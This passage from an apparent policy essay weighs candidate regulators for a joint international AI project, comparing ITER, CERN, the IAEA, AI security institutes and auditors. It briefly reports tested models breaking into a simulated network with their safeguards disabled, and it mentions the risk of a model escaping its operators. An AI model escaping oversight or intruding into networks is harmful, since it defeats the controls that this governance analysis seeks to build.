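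The most serious difference is speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold during the year's notice that ITER has to give before assembly. ITER's hold point has stayed in place for almost five years since the refusal, long enough for about sixteen doublings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, also notes the concern that AI will develop faster than institutions can respond.

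A faster regulator would help, and the illustrative 90 days would be slightly less than one doubling. To keep to that, its experts would have to work alongside the developers throughout the year instead of waiting for a file. But some objections cannot be settled in 90 days, and the effect of a longer hold would depend heavily on whether anyone else is allowed to continue. If the project had a monopoly on the largest models, as Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought propose, a long hold would delay the benefits of AI but would not let a less careful developer take the lead. If companies elsewhere could keep training, a refusal lasting even one year might leave the project so far behind that its members would withdraw or demand a more lenient regulator.

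## Who could credibly regulate an internationally owned AI project

No government body today appears to have the power to make an AI developer wait for permission before a large training run, so the founders of a joint project would have to give that power to someone. They could choose the host state's regulator, the regulators of several host states acting together, a panel of the members' AI security institutes, a new international inspectorate, or an internal safety body with outside auditors. The choice of host matters about as much as the choice of regulator.

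### What the regulator would need

The ITER and CERN cases suggest six tests for a credible regulator. The most important is whether it can withhold consent in advance. ITER's regulator has this power and has used it, while CERN's host states lack it.

The regulator also needs a standing right to enter the site, like the one ASNR has at ITER. For an AI project, that right has to include access to the model, because an inspector who sees only the chips will learn almost nothing.

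A credible regulator needs enough competent people to judge the operator's safety file, and they must be independent of the states that own the project. It also needs a means of enforcement that the project's legal immunity cannot block, such as France's control over tritium shipments to ITER. States outside the project have to accept the regulator's judgement too, because a dangerous model could harm their people. Governments outside Europe had no say in whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe enough to run.

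### The host's own regulator

A clause like Article 14 would require the project to follow the host's AI safety law. ITER shows that seven governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, can accept such a clause, and that a host's regulator can then refuse consent. The regulator also has other work, so its officials' jobs do not depend on the project continuing.

ITER follows its own internal rules outside the fields listed in Article 14, as the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations* explains. Those fields, which include nuclear safety and radiation protection, would cover almost nothing that an AI model can do. The founders of an AI project would need to write a clause that names training, internal use, transfers of the weights, computer security and incident reporting.

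The main difficulty is that no host has an AI counterpart to ASNR, France's nuclear safety regulator. The closest is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act but cannot refuse permission for a training run. It can demand documents, ask for a model's source code, evaluate models, require developers to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

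The office's fines would have little effect on a joint project. A project that sold nothing would have no turnover, so the largest possible fine would be 15 million euros, about 0.05% of the 30 billion euros that Petropoulos and colleagues expect their project to cost. The same limit would apply if the project refused to give the office access to the model.

The office is also small. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff in 2025 and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, so the office seems to have missed its target or lost people. Transformer put the office's budget at 46.5 million euros, less than half the 100 million pounds that Britain initially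 gave its own AI institute. ASNR has about fifteen times as many staff as the AI Office and eight times its budget, though it supervises a whole industry. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because licensing one project takes fewer people than supervising a market. Forty specialists assigned to a single AI project would be a strong team. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has now appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A determined host could probably find enough experts within a year or two, but it is less certain that it would let them refuse the project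 a licence.

### Several hosts acting together

A joint project would probably have data centres in more than one country. CERN found it difficult to run one machine under separate French and Swiss rules, and training a model in three countries at once would raise the same problem. If the host states regulated the project jointly, the other members would not have to trust a single government's officials, and each host could see whether the others were being lenient.

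CERN's version would be too weak for AI, because it gives the hosts no power to keep a machine switched off. The founders could solve this by requiring every host's consent. Suppose two regulators each wrongly approve one in five unsafe training runs and wrongly refuse one in ten safe ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 4% of unsafe runs (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one would refuse 19% of safe runs (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

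The two regulators would read the same file from the operator, so they would often make the same mistakes, and adding the second would improve safety less than if their mistakes were independent. A second veto would also give politicians another chance to block the project for political reasons. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would help, though an arbitrator could hardly tell a sincere but overcautious regulator from one acting on orders.

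### The members' AI security institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and these have practical knowledge that other public bodies lack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI's latest tests show how good this work can be. In consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong security controls, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. No model had completed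 AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

A panel of such institutes could pool their experts. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods, according to Christoph.

But testing a model is a different job from licensing a project. AISI is a research organisation within a British ministry, according to the web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and it cannot forbid anything. It tested models that already existed, and presumably needed OpenAI's help to switch the safeguards off. A licence would have to start before training, when there is no model to test. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).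 If a good institute can misjudge its own test by that much, any licence that relies on a forecast of abilities should include a wide margin.

The panel's members would also work for the governments that owned the project. The founders could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing the experts for fixed terms, letting a minority of institutes block a run, and inviting institutes from states outside the project. These measures would protect the panel from any single owner, but less so when all the owners wanted the same model quickly. The institutes would probably be more useful as expert advisers to another regulator, as IRSN was to ASN before the merger.

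### An international inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for common proposals for an "IAEA for AI", verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and sets safety standards, but it does not license reactors. Under its Statute, the standards apply to its own operations and to projects it assists. They apply to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. One of the standards describes regulation of nuclear safety as "a national responsibility" (IAEA). The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2024), a draft guide, leaves hold points to national law and regulators.

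The Statute gives the IAEA stronger powers over projects that states carry out with its assistance. The agency may examine a reactor's design and approve it only if it meets health and safety standards and serves no military purpose. It may also require safety measures and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data". The host's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. The founders of an AI project could copy much of this and add hold points.

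An inspectorate of this kind would be the easiest regulator for outside states to accept. Under the IAEA's rules, its board has 22 elected seats, most of them divided by region, and at most 17 seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the technological leaders cannot outvote the rest. An AI inspectorate could have a similar board, with most seats held by states that did not own the project.

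The inspectorate would be weak at enforcement. If a state does not correct a breach, the IAEA's board can cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and report the state to the UN Security Council. An AI project that already had its chips and weights would not need assistance, and one of its owners might well have a veto in the Security Council. The inspectorate would need something else to withhold, so the treaty could give it a veto over decrypting the weights. Forethought would leave that veto to the founders. Inspectors would still have to check that the operator kept no unencrypted copy.

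The inspectorate would also begin without staff or experience. If the founders were in a hurry, they could borrow experts from the institutes. They should be careful about giving it other duties. The IAEA has to promote nuclear energy as well as guard against its misuse, and an inspectorate that was similarly responsible for spreading the benefits of AI would have a reason to approve the project's requests.

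### A safety body inside the project

A safety department inside the project could start work at once, would understand the models better than any outsider, and would raise no secrecy problems. The IAEA regulates its own laboratories this way, through an independent regulator on its staff. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024), ten senior regulators from ten countries reviewed this arrangement in autumn 2024, the first such review of an organisation that does not belong to a single state.

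The reviewers found a well-established programme with surprising gaps. They wanted the IAEA to check whether its regulator had enough people and money, and to consider formal arrangements to protect the regulator's independence. The regulator still had to adopt final procedures for authorising work and develop an inspection programme. If the IAEA, which writes the world's nuclear safety standards, had these gaps, a new AI project with an impatient council would probably have worse ones.

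Outside auditors could correct some of this, and American developers are about to try them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place a month later, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

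Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These are good rules, and a joint project could adopt them.

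But the auditors check only whether a company has kept to its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer with lax standards could therefore pass every audit. The law firm Akerman compares the law to rules for selling shares, which make companies disclose risks but leave the public to judge them. Fines are capped at $3 million. The law might not cover a joint project at all, even one without immunity, because the audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and contributions from governments may not count as revenue.

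ITER's founders devised a better way to choose auditors, but they used it for finances and management, not safety. Under the ITER Agreement, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the council appoints a board of financial auditors. Every two years it also appoints a management assessor, who has full access to staff and records. The auditors and the assessor may not take instructions from any member, and they report only to the council. A safety auditor appointed in the same way would not depend on the operator for work. But the council could still ignore the auditor's report, so this arrangement would be useful alongside a regulator but a poor substitute for one.

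### The candidates compared

The table assumes that the founding treaty gives each body the powers that members might realistically accept.

| | Withhold consent | Right of entry | Competence | Independence from the owners | Enforcement | Acceptance by outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's regulator | Yes, once the host has a licensing law | Yes | Limited at present | Depends on the host's stake | Strong on its own territory | Low if the host leads the project |
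| Several hosts together | Yes, if CERN's model gains hold points | Yes | Better than one host's | Better than one host's | Strong if they agree | Moderate |
| Members' institutes | Only if the treaty makes them more than testers | Yes, to the model | Strongest of the public bodies | Weak | None of their own | Low, unless outsiders join |
| International inspectorate | Yes | Yes | None at first | Strong, if non-owners have a majority | Weak without the host's help or control of a key | Highest |
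| Internal body with auditors | Yes, but the council can overrule it | Complete | Strong | Weakest | Internal discipline only | Low |

An international inspectorate is the strongest candidate in theory, but it could not work without experts from the institutes and help from the host's police and courts. A host's regulator is the only candidate that has succeeded in a comparable case, though the owners of that facility had much less to lose from a delay.

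### Would a host stop a project it led?

ITER's members accepted French law for a machine with no military purpose. Their agreement commits them to use its technology "solely for peaceful purposes" (Article 20) and to share its results as widely as appropriate (Article 10). The members would lose time and money if France stopped ITER, but some members' defence ministries would fear losing a war if a regulator stopped a joint AI project.

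Close allies cooperate on sensitive military matters. Britain and France, for example, have a treaty to cooperate on the safety and security of nuclear weapons and the certification of stockpiles (UK government). But each keeps its own weapons, and neither can disarm the other by refusing a permit. Governments that gave up their national AI efforts for a joint project would take a larger risk.

Member states have a reason to accept a safety stop, because it usually protects them as well. A model that escapes its operators, or that a rival steals, is worth little to the states that paid for it. Most refusals would also be modest. In 2022, ASN asked ITER to finish its design and prove its case, not to give up fusion. Members would probably accept a delay of some weeks if the regulator gave clear technical reasons, but they would probably be much less willing to accept an indefinite delay while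 a rival trained a similar model.

The host's own incentives are a separate problem, and a simple model shows why they differ between fusion and AI. Let p be the chance that going ahead causes a disaster, H the total harm, and C the total cost of stopping. For everyone together, stopping is worthwhile if pH is greater than C. A host that bears a share h of the harm and a share s of the cost gains from stopping only if:

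p > (s/h) × (C/H)

Nearly all the harm from a tritium leak at ITER would fall on France, which pays only part of Europe's roughly 45% share of the construction cost. France therefore has reason to stop ITER at less than half the risk that would justify stopping it for everyone together. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the AI project, but it has only about 4% of the world's population. If a disaster harmed people equally everywhere, the United States would have reason to stop the project only at about 13 times the risk that would justify stopping it for the world as a whole.

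This is crude, because shares in a project are a poor measure of who would benefit from it, and any sane government would stop a project that was likely to kill its own citizens, whatever happened to everyone else. But the direction is probably right, and military rivalry widens the gap, because a host that leads the project would have the most to lose if a rival overtook it.

### An American, European or small neutral host

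The United States is the most likely host, since the leading developers are mostly American, but its regulator would be the hardest for other countries to trust. It has no federal licence for AI models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, so other members of the project would doubt that its approvals were based only on safety. They would doubt a refusal even more if it applied to work they had asked for. US state laws, such as Illinois's, could not fill the gap, because a federal treaty that granted immunity would override them.

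An American host could also seize the project. If France seized ITER, it would have an unfinished reactor that needed parts from six other members. But a government that seized a data centre containing the model's weights could use the model the same day, unless the other members held some of the keys.

The EU would be a better host for regulation. It already has an AI law and an AI Office that can compel developers to cooperate, and no single government controls either. If the EU held 15% of the project, s/h would be just under 3, since it has about 5.5% of the world's population. The main concern is that the AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which has just helped launch an AI laboratory of its own with seven governments. If the Commission owned part of a joint project, it would be regulating itself. The EU could make the office independent, as France did with its nuclear regulator.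 It would be harder to persuade the United States to put its best models in Europe.

A small neutral state such as Singapore or Switzerland would have no military ambitions for the project, and nobody would suspect it of wanting to lead the world in AI. But during the review of the Large Hadron Collider, the Swiss authorities relied on CERN and the French for information, and reviewing an AI project would require far more expertise. The large members could also threaten to move the project elsewhere, and the host would lose jobs and tax revenue if they did.

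Being small does not by itself improve a host's incentives either. Singapore has about 0.07% of the world's population, so if it received even 1% of the benefits, its share of the benefits would be about 14 times its share of the population, a slightly worse ratio than that of the United States. A small host would be a good regulator only if it had almost no stake in the project and could borrow experts. It would also have to protect the model weights from the spies of much larger countries.

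### Making a refusal hold

If the founders cannot trust the host to stop the project, they could put the regulator in another state. Data centres in Texas, for example, could need consent from a commission in Geneva. This removes much of the host's influence over the decision, but the commission would have no police to enforce it. The treaty would therefore have to oblige the host to carry out stop orders without judging their merits, if necessary by cutting off the electricity. A powerful host could still refuse, but it would be openly breaking a treaty with its partners, some of which might make its chips or the machines that produce them.

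Stop orders would have to remain in force during a dispute. Under the ITER Agreement, the chair of the council has 30 days to convene a mediation and another 60 to conclude it. A training run that continued in the meantime could easily finish before the mediator reported.

Spreading the data centres over several countries makes it harder for one host to seize everything, but also harder for one host to stop everything, since the operator could move the work. The founders could give each host the right to stop the model at every site, and let only the common regulator allow it to restart. Rival hosts would be tempted to abuse this right, so the regulator would need to confirm or lift each stop within days.

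Publication is the easiest remedy and perhaps the most realistic. ASNR puts its letters to ITER online. An AI regulator could not publish as much, because a detailed account of a security flaw would help thieves, but it could publish the date of each application, the decision and the general reason for it. The IAEA's board has to report a breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, so a state cannot keep it secret. A government that overruled a published refusal would have to explain itself to its own voters and to other states.

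The most credible arrangement would probably combine several of these. A commission created by treaty, with most members from states that did not own the project, would grant or refuse consent. Experts on loan from the AI institutes would examine the files, and the host would enforce the decisions. The United States is unlikely to agree to this at present, given that its government has asked its developers only for voluntary promises.

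### The case against a joint project

Some people who oppose building any such project argue that a joint project with immunity and no safety clause would be less regulated than the companies it replaced. This seems right, and it is a good reason to oppose a project whose treaty grants immunity but postpones the licence. It does not rule out a project whose treaty both grants immunity and requires a licence.

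More pessimistic critics argue that nobody could regulate the most capable models, because their abilities would exceed what any test could measure. AISI's experience with Zero Energy supports this to some extent. However, a regulator does not have to understand a model completely, because it can refuse a licence if the operator has not proved its case. This answers the critics only if refusal can be permanent. Governments that had spent 30 billion euros might accept a delayed model, but many would not accept having none. Unless the founders are prepared for that outcome, the critics are right that a licence for the most dangerous models would be a formality.

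Other opponents would prefer a treaty that limits frontier AI everywhere. This would avoid creating a single project with enormous power, and it would not depend on a host's willingness to restrain itself. But it would need the same things as a credible regulator for a joint project: inspectors with access to data centres, experts who could judge what a training run might produce, and a way to detect secret runs.

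Governments could create an AI inspectorate before deciding whether to build a joint project, restrict all AI developers, or do both. ITER's members benefited from this order, because France had been licensing nuclear installations for more than forty years when they signed their treaty. An AI inspectorate created after the project would have to ask the owners for its powers when they already had a model they wanted to use.
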